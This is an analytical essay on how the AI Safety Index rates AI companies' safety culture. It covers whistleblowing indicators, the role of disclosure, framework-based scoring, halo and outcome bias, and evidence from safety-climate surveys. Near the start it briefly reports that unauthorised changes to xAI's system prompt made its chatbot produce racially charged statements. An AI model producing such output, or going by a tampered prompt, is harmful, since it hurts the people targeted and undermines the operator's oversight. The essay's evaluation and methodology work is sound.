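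An incident can improve a company's record elsewhere in the Index. In February and May 2025, someone made unauthorised changes to the standing instructions, or system prompt, for xAI's chatbot. After the second change led the chatbot to make racially charged statements, xAI began publishing its system prompts. One of the Index's indicators covers whether companies publish the system prompts of their deployed models, and only Anthropic and xAI had done so. Because the failure led to the transparency, xAI's result on this indicator is not evidence that transparency prevents failures.

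### The nearest thing to a measure of culture

The indicator closest to safety culture is the one for reporting culture, whose full title is Reporting Culture and Whistleblowing Track Record. It is one of four in Governance and Accountability. The Future of Life Institute lists six kinds of evidence for it:

- documented whistleblowing cases
- the use and enforcement of agreements that forbid employees to disclose information or criticise the company
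- signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent
- outside evidence on whether employees feel safe to speak
- patterns of safety information leaking to the public
- departures linked to how the company governs safety

The institute says that the indicator focuses on "demonstrated behavior and outcomes rather than written policy statements". That is a sensible response to companies whose policies look better than their conduct, but it means that the Index's main evidence about culture is largely past outcomes. Whistleblowing cases, leaks and departures become visible after the relationship between an employee and the company has broken down, but raters can record leadership signals and confidentiality agreements before any dispute.

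The institute also says that a good company would have no credible retaliation case in the past 24 months, and at least one anonymous survey in which 70 per cent or more of staff agreed that they could raise safety concerns without fear. Evidence from the past 24 months should count twice as much as older evidence, so that companies get credit for reforming.

The survey would measure safety climate directly and could reveal a problem before anyone had suffered retaliation. But the evidence sheet contains no survey results for any of the nine companies, so reviewers had nothing to compare with the 70 per cent benchmark. No one can confirm that they gave recent evidence double weight, because they never graded the indicator separately. They commented on Alibaba's dismissal in November 2021 of an employee who had accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The dismissal was well outside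 the 24 months, but under the institute's rule it could still count at half weight.

The reviewers mostly had a list of disputes. OpenAI had fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a planned erotica feature, although the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination. Meta had obtained an emergency ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. For xAI, the sheet describes a leak about a project in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train its chatbot.

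Several disputes have little to do with AI safety. One concerns a Google sales employee who said the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's sexual boasting to clients. A judge dismissed all her claims. Another concerns a former director of Google's cloud business who said he had faced retaliation for reporting that his supervisor was often drunk at work. Cases like these might still be informative, because a company that punishes complaints about drunkenness may also punish complaints about dangerous models. But a very large employer will have more disputes of every kind than a start-up, and the sheet doesn't adjust for the number of employees. A fairer comparison would divide credible cases by the number of staff or, better, by the number of concerns staff had raised.

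No company publishes the information needed for that. In a separate check, the institute found no evidence that any of the nine companies regularly measured the outcomes of internal reports, cases of retaliation and the satisfaction of those who report.

### What reviewers made of an empty record

For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation, leaks or disputes over confidentiality agreements. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that there were also no reported incidents. All three companies received an F in Governance and Accountability.

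A period without known problems is weak evidence of a good safety culture, so it was right not to give the companies much credit for one. The evidence is even weaker when problems might not become known. For example, an employee at a company without a clear reporting channel may give up on a complaint and leave no public record of it.

The track record also did not dominate the grades in this domain. Three companies with no reported whistleblowing or retaliation incidents since the summer of 2025 failed, while Anthropic, which also had none, received a B, the highest grade. Anthropic gets credit in the sheets for renouncing non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, but it differs from the three failing companies mostly in its trust and its published policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba all had documented disputes, yet they scored higher than those three companies.

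The scores for whistleblowing policies help explain this. The institute assessed each policy on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the company forbids retaliation, and gave an average score out of 10. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI scored 1.0, Alibaba and Mistral 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai zero. The four highest scorers also had the four best governance grades.

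Within that group, though, Google's policy scored almost the same as Anthropic's, but Google got a C- for governance and Anthropic got a B. The two also differ in legal structure and in how much of the policy they publish, so the disputes at Google may not explain the whole difference. But reviewers did say the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. They were harshest about Meta, and thought its action over the memoir undermined a reasonable set of rules. Whether a company passed seems to have depended on its documents, and incidents then lowered the grades of companies with good documents.

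The institute acknowledges that the Index's focus on observable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". It also says that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

### The grades without Current Harms

Readers can remove the whole Current Harms domain from the Index and average the other five, but they cannot remove the incidents alone. For xAI, the remaining grades are D-, D, F, F and D, which are worth 0.7, 1.0, 0, 0 and 1.0 and average 0.54. The third column of the table shows this average for every company.

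| Company | Published overall score | Five-domain average from letters | Range implied by the published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.52 | 2.59–2.65 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.12 | 2.28–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.94 | 1.95–2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.38–1.44 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.64–0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.64–0.78 |
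| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26–0.40 |

The top four companies keep their order. xAI moves from seventh place to fifth, just ahead of Alibaba and further ahead of Z.ai.

The move is less certain than it looks from the letter grades. The institute seems to round scores down to the next letter grade, since xAI's overall score of 0.65 became an F although it was much closer to a D- (0.7). An F in a domain can therefore mean any score from zero to just under 0.7, and treating it as zero understates the scores of the weaker companies, which have many Fs.

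The published overall scores allow a better estimate. xAI's overall score of 0.65 means that its six domain scores add up to about 3.9. Its Current Harms score was between 0 and 0.7, which leaves 3.2 to 3.9 for the other five domains, or an average of 0.64 to 0.78. The last column repeats this calculation for the other companies. The results confirm the order of the top four, but the ranges for xAI, Z.ai and Alibaba overlap. Without Current Harms, xAI scores roughly the same as the two Chinese companies and may or may not rank above them.

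Past incidents don't account for the whole change either. Removing the Current Harms domain also removes the benchmark tests, on which Z.ai and Alibaba did well. Alibaba's model scored highest on one set of tests and Z.ai's on another, and a C- in Current Harms was the best grade either company received in any domain. When averages are calculated from the letter grades alone, removing the domain raises xAI's by only 0.09, while it lowers Alibaba's by 0.20 and Z.ai's by 0.23. So the gap closes mainly because the Chinese companies lose their best grade.

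The remaining average still includes the whistleblowing record, as part of Governance and Accountability. Removing that domain as well leaves the companies in the same order, with Anthropic on 2.40, OpenAI on 2.15, Google DeepMind on 2.00 and Meta on 1.08. A cleaner record of incidents therefore does not explain why the top companies lead the Index, unless the reviewers' knowledge of incidents also influenced their grades for frameworks, testing and research.

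### Do high grades reward disclosure?

Disclosure could also explain the ratings, since documents and statements make up nearly half of the Index under equal weighting. Many of the practices are also visible only because a company chose to describe them. For example, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F in Risk Assessment because, according to the institute, they offered little or nothing to assess. An F could therefore mean that a company tested its models badly, or that it tested them well and published nothing.

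The five companies that answered the institute's survey are the five with the highest published scores. Answering was one of the 37 indicators, but it was in a domain of ten, so under equal weighting it contributes less than 2 per cent of the overall score. The answers could help a company much more by supplying evidence for other indicators. For instance, Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, and part of its 5.6 out of 10 comes from details that Google gave in the survey.

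The letter grades support the same conclusion. Across the nine companies, the grade for Information Sharing has a correlation of 0.98 with the average of the other five domains. The equivalent figure is 0.74 for Current Harms and between 0.91 and 0.95 for the remaining four domains. A company's Information Sharing grade therefore predicts its other grades better than its Current Harms grade does. With nine companies and grades this coarse, the exact figures aren't very reliable and the difference between 0.98 and 0.95 means nothing, but the figure for Current Harms is still distinctly lower than the others.

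These correlations would also arise if some companies were more careful than others. A company that runs many safety tests has more to publish, and one with nothing good to report has a reason not to publish. Reviewers with a favourable general impression of a company could also produce the same pattern.

Some evidence also counts against the simplest version of the disclosure explanation. Google DeepMind came third although it publishes neither its system prompts nor a specification of how its models should behave, while xAI got a failing grade despite publishing its system prompts and a safety framework. Reviewers also didn't take documents at face value. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development, and noted that company leaders' reassuring statements often differed from what their companies did.

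Even so, a company could probably raise its grade by publishing more. Alongside the Index, the Future of Life Institute suggests how each company could improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Its suggestions for DeepSeek include publishing a full safety framework and publicising a whistleblowing policy. If DeepSeek published both documents and its employees ignored them, its next grade might rise without any change in its culture.

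Some scorecards avoid the ambiguity by explicitly measuring documentation. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scores what developers disclose about their models under 23 headings with fixed weights. Safety evaluations make up 25 per cent of the score, critical risks 20 per cent and training data 15 per cent. The total is clearly a measure of disclosure rather than culture, and readers can recompute it with different weights. A scorecard like this could also help test the Index. If reviewers gave very different grades to two companies that had disclosed the same amount, disclosure could not explain the difference.

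### Scoring culture from a company's own sentences

A rater could exclude past outcomes entirely by reading only companies' commitments. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has moved in this direction. Its 2024 ratings drew on all of a company's public documents, while the newer *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed only the safety frameworks of 12 companies. These frameworks are policies that describe how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks. One reason for the change was that some companies publish much more than others, which could favour the larger ones.

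The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 per cent if the framework omitted the matter to 100 per cent if its treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. For every score, the researchers published their reasoning and the sentences they relied on, so readers can challenge a particular judgement, which they can't do with the Index's averaged grades.

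Three of the criteria concern risk culture: the tone leaders set, awareness of risk among staff, and whether employees can speak up. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest for risk awareness, at 75 per cent. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers. It also mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs. xAI scored 50 per cent because it said it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. Anthropic scored the same for requiring regular information security training for staff.

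None of this evidence is an accident or a scandal. If one of NVIDIA's systems had caused a disaster the day after the researchers finished, the framework's text and its score of 75 per cent would have stayed the same. This makes the score less circular, but not completely free of circularity, because a company may rewrite its framework after a failure. A rater can avoid this problem by scoring the version in force before the failure.

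The drawback, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that a framework may not reflect what a company does. They scored whether it described a process, without judging whether the process was any good. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report test results, although its framework promised to share such results. xAI scored 50 per cent on the tone set by leaders, partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models".

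The scores for speaking up depend heavily on which document a company puts its policies in. xAI scored 75 per cent, because its framework mentions whistleblower protections, including for reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI scored 25 per cent, because its framework mentions a policy for raising concerns but does not promise protection from retaliation. In the Index's assessment of whistleblowing policies, which also drew on separate policy documents and survey answers, OpenAI scored 5.4 out of 10 and xAI 1.0. The assessments are some months apart, but the order probably reversed because OpenAI had put most of its rules in a separate document. Neither assessment can establish whether an engineer at either company would dare to use the whistleblowing rules.

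When a score is based on wording, a company can also raise it by getting good advice on what to write. The Emirati company G42 came third overall with 24 per cent, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and shared the top score of 90 per cent for speaking up. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. G42 may be as careful as its framework suggests, but SaferAI knows what it looks for in a framework and is well placed to help a company score highly, whatever the company does afterwards.

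The two ratings agree fairly well on the five companies that appear in both. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both and xAI comes last in both, while Meta and Google DeepMind swap places, scoring 21 and 20 per cent in the framework study. Since the framework study used no incidents, this agreement is further evidence that incidents do not determine the top of the Index. It does not independently confirm that the Index measures safety, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own Safety Frameworks domain, so both groups of raters read some of the same documents.

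## Do raters judge a lab by its reputation and results?

Reviewers' prior knowledge of a lab can influence all the grades they give it, even those based on other evidence. Psychologists have measured this kind of influence in experiments where they control what each person knows. Researchers in management and finance have looked for it in ratings of large companies.

### Groups that learned how they had done

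The organisational psychologist Barry Staw reported the classic experiment in *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (Staw, 1974), though researchers usually cite the 1975 version. He had students work in small groups to estimate a company's sales and earnings, then told randomly chosen groups that they had done well and the rest that they had done badly. Members of the supposedly successful groups described their group as more cohesive, and its communication as better, than members of the other groups did.

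Staw assigned the good news at random, so the two sets of groups should have communicated equally well on average. The difference in their answers therefore came from the news. This is a problem for surveys that measure an organisation's habits and its success at the same time. If successful teams report good communication, a researcher may conclude that communication made them successful. Staw's groups would have produced the same correlation, even though their communication had no effect on the result they heard.

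Results can also change how a group behaves. In *Effects of Performance on Leadership, Cohesiveness, Influence, Satisfaction, and Subsequent Performance* (Farris and Lim, 1968), 200 management students acted out a case about a change in work procedures. Farris and Lim altered the foreman's role to give some groups a record of high performance and others a record of low performance. Foremen of groups with a good record were more supportive. The two experiments differ because Staw's groups heard their results after they had finished working, too late to affect how they communicated, whereas Farris and Lim's foremen knew the record before the discussion began. In a real company, results can change both how people behave and how they rate that behavior, and a survey taken after a good year would not separate the two effects.

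### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Staw's students described their own groups, while raters of AI labs judge other people's decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, studied that kind of judgement by giving 20 undergraduates descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

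Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. When the researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count, seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher on average.

A physician may know things that a short description leaves out, so a student could reasonably take a death as a sign that the physician had missed something. To avoid this problem, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles, where the description left out nothing relevant that the gambler knew. In one case, a man can take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, with the gamble settled by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave his decision to gamble an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took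 the $200 instead, they rated that choice higher if they learned that he would have lost the gamble.

The medical experiment was small, and each student saw both versions of every case, so some remembered an earlier answer and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64. *Prospective Outcome Bias* (Lewis and Simmons, 2019) notes that the bias also affects ethical judgements, which matters here because a culture grade is partly a judgement of a company's values.

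The evidence that outcomes sway judgments is weaker for lasting qualities than for single decisions. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students also predicted the physician's future competence on a 100-point scale. A good outcome raised the prediction by only about 3 points on average across six pairs of cases, and one pair accounted for more than half of that. Each student again saw both versions, which tends to shrink the effect. Still, a lab's safety culture is more like a physician's competence than like one decision to operate, so the large effects in the other experiments may overstate how much outcomes sway experts when they grade a company.

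### Reading culture from an accident

Accident investigators always know the outcome, and they have to work out what people knew beforehand. In *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, Barry Strauch (2015), of the United States' National Transportation Safety Board, doubts that they can measure a company's culture after an accident. He points out that an accident can affect employees deeply, and that questionnaires mostly record attitudes, which may not be stable. Watching people at work gives a richer picture but takes too long. One researcher he cites spent two years working for a grain company to learn how its employees really treated safety. A checklist of safety programmes isn't enough either, because such programmes protect only against risks the company has recognised.

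Strauch recommends examining specific decisions instead. Investigators should establish what went wrong, decide whether the organisation rather than one employee was at fault, and ask whether the accident would have happened without that fault. They should then ask whether the company acted against information that it already had or that should have been obvious. They can draw conclusions about culture only after these steps.

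His method works well for a crash in Washington, DC, on 22 June 2009, when a subway train ran into a stationary one, killing nine people. Faulty track circuits failed to detect the stopped train. The transit authority had known since a near-collision about five years earlier that parts of its signalling system were failing. It replaced components on that section of track two months before the crash and later did more maintenance, but the signals were still unreliable six days before the crash. The authority did not order trains to slow down there.

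An inspector could have recorded all of this on 21 June, before the crash, and criticised the authority just as strongly, so the criticism doesn't depend on the deaths. But the investigators knew which section of track to examine because of the crash. Other transit systems may have run trains over equally unreliable circuits without an accident, and nobody would have investigated them. Strauch also asks how far investigators should blame a company for missing a risk that few others in its industry had noticed.

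*Investigating safety culture*, by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, also cautions that a bad outcome is not always evidence of a poor culture, and advises care with staff surveys taken after an accident. *Safety management systems safety culture*, a presentation for the International Transport Forum, adds that a deficiency in one part of a company's safety management does not make the whole system defective. Reviewers overlook this when they let a scandal about a chatbot's images lower their opinion of how well its developer tests for biological risks.

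### Do company ratings look backwards?

*Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies is a well-known possible example of the halo effect. Executives, directors and analysts score companies on attributes such as product quality and social responsibility. Companies with good financial results tended to score well on all of them. Brad Brown and Susan Perry proposed a correction in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 1994. They suggested predicting each company's score from its financial results and keeping only the part that those results did not predict.

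The correction can remove too much. If good managers produce both better products and higher profits, removing everything in a rating that profits predict also removes some accurate information about the managers. The same problem arises when a researcher controls for past accidents to see what a safety rating adds.

Pollution allows a clearer test, because companies must report it to a regulator whatever the raters think of them. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007; journal version 2009) used pollution records to test the environmental ratings of the research firm KLD. The sample was 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003. KLD gave each company a yes or no on seven "concerns", such as substantial emissions and regulatory problems, and on seven "strengths", such as pollution prevention and recycling.

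The concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well. Companies with more concerns also had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years, and the difference was statistically significant. The strengths did not accurately predict pollution or violations.

Chatterji and colleagues also calculated how well a rating should forecast. If customers want only a summary of the past, the best rating forecasts future pollution exactly as well as past records do. If customers also care about the future, the best rating should forecast better than past records alone, because it can reflect what managers are doing now. They found evidence that KLD did not make the best use of public data, which suggests an investor could have made better forecasts without buying anything.

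KLD's concerns resemble the incident indicators in the AI Safety Index, and its strengths resemble the Index's indicators of policies and practices. KLD's strengths failed as predictors, which weakens the case for improving AI ratings by replacing incidents with practices. The strengths may have failed because heavy polluters have the most to gain from prevention programmes, so a programme would be a sign of a large pollution problem as well as of good management.

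Delmas and Blass found in *Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance* that companies' ratings differed significantly depending on whether the rater looked at toxic releases and legal compliance or at the quality of policies and disclosure.

KLD did better on other subjects. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity*, an article in *Business & Society*, reports that KLD's ratings of diversity and corporate governance predicted companies' later performance in those areas, and that past performance did not entirely explain this. So raters can sometimes detect something about a company's management that its past record does not show. Nobody knows yet whether they can do this for safety at AI labs, because there are no records of AI harms as complete as the pollution records.

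### Scores that changed after the fact

Results can also affect a score years later, when a rater revises its past scores. Many investors use ESG scores, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Rewriting History II* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2020) compared two copies of the historical scores from Refinitiv, a leading provider, downloaded in 2018 and 2020. Many companies' scores for the same years differed between the copies. *Discussion of "Rewriting History II"* (Liang, 2021) reports that 87 per cent of the scores in the sample had gone down. The changes were related to companies' past stock returns, size and profitability, although the direction of these relationships varied between parts of the score.

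A later version of the study, *Is History Repeating Itself?*, shows that the rewriting can change research results. Companies with higher scores had performed better on the stock market in the rewritten data, but the original data showed no such relationship. The rewriting also continued after the first two downloads. In a presentation of the research, Berg showed a company whose score history was different in each of three downloads.

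Suppose two companies each scored 60 for 2015, and one then prospered while the other struggled. In 2020 the rater raises the prosperous company's 2015 score to 65 and lowers the other's to 55. An analyst who downloads the data after that will find that the company with the higher 2015 score did better, and may conclude that the score predicts success. But investors in 2015 couldn't have used the scores to make that prediction, because the scores were equal then.

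Refinitiv may have rewarded success unintentionally. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings* (2024) notes that Refinitiv changed its scoring method in 2020, and a rater with a new method may reasonably recalculate its old scores to keep them comparable. But the recalculated scores can't be used to test how well the rater could forecast. The AI Safety Index is less exposed to this problem because the Future of Life Institute publishes each edition as a separate report with a cut-off date for evidence, so anyone testing the Index can use the original grades.

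### What the Index's reviewers could see

The panel graded companies under conditions that made a halo effect possible. Reviewers could see the companies' names and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute also gave every reviewer the grading sheets for all six domains, so a reviewer grading safety frameworks could see the list of incidents. Most of the panel had served on the previous edition, so they had probably already formed opinions of most of the companies.

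These conditions could have produced a halo effect, but they don't show that one changed the reviewers' grades, and the reviewers' comments can be read either way. In the Risk Assessment domain, for example, one reviewer complained that the companies' focus was "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Knowing about lawsuits over users' deaths may have influenced that reviewer's grade. The comment may also be fair, because companies should test for harms that their users actually suffer.

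Some of the grades and comments are evidence against a strong halo effect. Anthropic, which leads the Index, received a B+ for Information Sharing but a D+ for Existential Safety. One reviewer described Alibaba's benchmark results as "stronger than expected", which suggests that the reviewer began with a low opinion of the company and gave it credit anyway. A weaker halo effect could still have moved many grades by a third of a letter without being obvious.

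Outsiders can't investigate further because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A domain average of C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F. Publishing the spread would at least show how much the result depended on who was on the panel. But agreement would not rule out a halo effect, because the reviewers may all have read the same news, as may the experts behind the World Bank's governance scores.

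If the institute released the individual grades without reviewers' names, a researcher could compare the correlation between one reviewer's grades in two domains with the correlation between two different reviewers' grades in those domains. If each reviewer has a general impression of each company, the first correlation will be higher. The difference would roughly indicate how strongly personal impressions affect the grades, although it would miss any impression that the whole panel shares. This would take little work, since the grades already exist.

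### When reputation is informative

A reviewer may be right to consider reputation. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. Both conditions fit the AI industry, where companies know far more about their models than outsiders do and choose what to publish.

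Reputation can also contain information that isn't on the grading sheet. Suppose two labs have identical whistleblowing policies, but a reviewer has heard from several former employees that one lab ignores its policy. The reviewer can grade that lab more accurately if the names are visible, because without them the reviewer would have to give both labs the same grade.

A lab's reputation for caution might even make its culture more cautious. Such a lab may attract engineers who care about safety, and they may be more willing to object to a rushed launch. It may also disclose more, because it expects a fair hearing and wants to protect its reputation, and outsiders can then find mistakes that the lab missed. After a few years, a favourable grade that was first based on little more than hearsay could be accurate. It would still be a poor guide to what had caused the lab's good record in the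 meantime.

Ratings may not improve conduct in this way. Cornaggia's *ESG Ratings Management* found that companies reported better performance on the criteria a rater had given more emphasis, but found no evidence that their behaviour changed. The improvements appeared cosmetic and were larger at companies whose investors and customers cared about ESG. However, this evidence is about reporting, and a reputation could still change a lab by affecting who it hires. A researcher could test this by checking whether a lab's applicants changed after its reputation did, and whether its safety practices changed only later.

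### Regrading the evidence blind

The most direct way to look for a halo is to have new reviewers grade the same evidence without knowing which company it describes. An organiser could prepare four versions of the grading sheets for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks and assign reviewers to them at random. One version would have the companies' names and a list of their incidents, another only the names, another only the incidents, and the last neither. A difference in grades between the versions with and without names would show that the names influenced reviewers. Varying names and incidents separately would also help show whether a company's general prestige affects grades more than its scandals do.

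A change in the grades would not show whether the names had been misleading the reviewers or informing them. To find that out, a researcher would need a later and independent check, such as an audit by people with access to the companies' staff and records. The possible explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Gap between well-regarded and poorly regarded labs when names and incidents are hidden | Which grades agree better with a later audit? |
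|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | Shrinks | Blind grades |
| Reputation carries accurate information | Shrinks | Named grades |
| Reputation has improved the culture | Remains, if the better practices appear in the evidence | Either |

The explanations can all be partly true, so a real result would probably reflect a mixture of them. The last row also fits labs that were careful before they were well known, and only their history could show whether the carefulness or the fame came first.

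A panel of seven is too small for this experiment. The smaller of the two main effect sizes that Aiyer and colleagues found was 0.77 standard deviations. If hiding the incidents had an effect that large, the experiment would need about 28 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect half that size would take roughly four times as many. The organiser could recruit graduate students and policy researchers, but they might be more or less prone to the halo effect than the professors on the panel.

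Disguising the companies would also be difficult. Anyone who follows the industry would recognise Anthropic from a description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and removing the description would remove evidence about its governance. The organiser could ask reviewers at the end to guess each company, then check whether the results differed for those who guessed wrong.

If the lab were invented, reviewers couldn't recognise it. The organiser could write realistic documents about the lab, give them to every reviewer, and tell a random half that one of its models had later caused serious harm. As in Baron and Hershey's gambles, the reviewers would need to know that the documents left out nothing relevant, because otherwise they could reasonably treat the harm as evidence that something was missing. The difference between the two groups' grades would show how much news of an incident affects people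 who grade AI labs, but not how much it had affected the grades of any real company.

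## Do safety culture surveys predict accidents, or do accidents predict the surveys?

Outside reviewers know an AI lab mostly through its documents and the news, while its employees see what happens when a test would delay a launch. Surveying employees might therefore keep a lab's reputation from influencing its safety grade. Workers at factories, oil platforms and nuclear plants have answered safety surveys for decades, and researchers have compared their answers with accident records. Most of these surveys measure safety climate, even when they are called safety culture surveys.

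### Which came first, the injury or the answer?

Suppose a researcher surveys several warehouses in December, counts the injuries at each one since January, and finds more injuries where the scores are worse. The injuries came first, so they may have lowered the scores. Beus and colleagues therefore treat such studies as tests of how injuries affect safety climate, although most of the researchers who ran them saw the injuries as a result of the climate. To test whether climate predicts injuries, a researcher has to survey workers first and count the injuries afterwards.

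Beus and colleagues sorted the existing studies by whether injuries came before or after the survey, then combined them in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of their results. They also separated studies of individuals from studies of groups, such as work crews or whole sites. The studies of individuals provide almost no evidence on whether surveys predict injuries, because the injuries came before the survey in 32 of them and after it in only one, which had 49 workers.

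The studies of groups were more evenly divided:

| | Injuries before the survey | Injuries after the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 10 | 11 |
| Combined sample | 251 | 448 |
| Average correlation | −0.26 | −0.22 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | −0.41 to −0.10 | −0.37 to −0.07 |
| Average correlation, corrected for unreliable questionnaires | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Average period over which injuries were counted | 16 months | 9 months |
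| Average share of off-topic questions | 28% | 4% |

The correlations are negative because a better climate goes with fewer injuries. Beus and colleagues' main finding is that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries, but they call the difference very small, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The samples are also small for a meta-analysis because group-level studies count a whole crew or site as one case. Both relationships are modest. A correlation of −0.24 means climate accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in later injuries.

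The last row of the table gives another reason to doubt the difference. Four specialists, who didn't know who had written the questionnaires, estimated how many of the questions had nothing to do with safety policies, procedures or practices. Scores on questionnaires with more off-topic content correlated more strongly with past injuries. This was probably mainly because of questions about how dangerous the job is. Among groups, answers to these had a correlation of −0.47 with earlier injuries, though in only three tiny studies. People in dangerous jobs get hurt more often and also describe their jobs as dangerous. Off-topic questions were much more common in the studies of earlier injuries, which could explain why those studies found the slightly stronger relationship.

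The relationship also weakened the longer researchers counted injuries after a survey, and this accounted for 39 per cent of the differences between the 11 studies' results. For injuries before the survey, the length of the count made no difference. This may be because workers remember an amputation for years, while the managers a survey describes may have left by the time later injuries happen.

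Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis had found the opposite order, with a correlation of −0.22 when injuries came before the survey and −0.33 when they came after. But Clarke combined studies of individuals with studies of groups. In Beus and colleagues' data, the relationship between past injuries and climate was weaker for individuals (−0.16) than for groups, and nearly all the studies of individuals used past injuries. Including them would weaken the average correlation for past injuries and barely change the one for later injuries, which could produce Clarke's result. Together, the two meta-analyses give good reason to think that the influence runs both ways, but not that either direction is stronger.

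Some survey questions predict injuries better than others. Employees' views of management's commitment to safety had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries across ten studies, and this was the only theme whose relationship with later injuries was consistent across workplaces. In four studies, groups that thought well of their safety procedures later had slightly more injuries, although that may have been chance. If the same is true at AI labs, asking engineers what their managers do under pressure would be more useful than asking whether the lab has good procedures.

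### Following the same sites over time

A meta-analysis combines workplaces that differ in many ways, so studies that follow the same workplaces for several years can be more informative. Neal and Griffin published one of the few such studies in 2006. They recorded workgroups' accidents for five years and surveyed the groups' safety climate in the second and fourth years. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) points out that accidents in this study did not predict later climate. Climate in the second year predicted accidents in the fifth year but not in the third or fourth. There is no obvious reason a good climate would take three years to reduce accidents, so the fifth-year result may have been chance.

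Bergman and colleagues had much more data. In 2007 a multinational chemical manufacturer surveyed its staff on questions such as whether site managers were strict about safety even when work fell behind schedule. The researchers matched answers from 7,467 employees at 42 sites with more than 14,000 incidents from the two years on either side of the survey. They adjusted for each site's region, how hazardous its chemical process was, and several features of its workforce.

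The company graded its incidents by severity. Minor incidents included small cuts and damage of less than $10,000. More serious ones included broken bones, cuts that needed stitches and damage of up to $150,000. The table shows how much of the variation between sites the survey alone explained as the researchers counted incidents over longer and longer periods.

| Period counted after the survey | Minor incidents | More serious incidents |
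|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 months | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| 3 months | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 4 months | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 12 months | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 24 months | 5.4% | 0.9% |

The survey predicted minor incidents about equally well for two years, but after three months it was nearly useless for predicting more serious ones. Bergman and colleagues suggest that managers respond to serious incidents, but not minor ones, by changing how the site works, which makes the survey out of date. They recommend surveying staff at least every three months.

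One unusually good month is weak evidence for this. More serious incidents are uncommon in any single month, so a few sites could have produced the 10.8 per cent. The researchers also made 96 forecasts, covering four kinds of incident over 24 periods, and judged them by effect size because 42 sites were too few for reliable significance tests. With so many forecasts, a few would look impressive by luck. The results for minor incidents are more believable because they barely change from the tenth month onwards.

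The survey scores also tracked past minor incidents about as closely as they predicted later ones. Minor incidents in the year before the survey explained 7.8 per cent of the variation in climate, while climate explained 5.8 per cent of the variation in later minor incidents.

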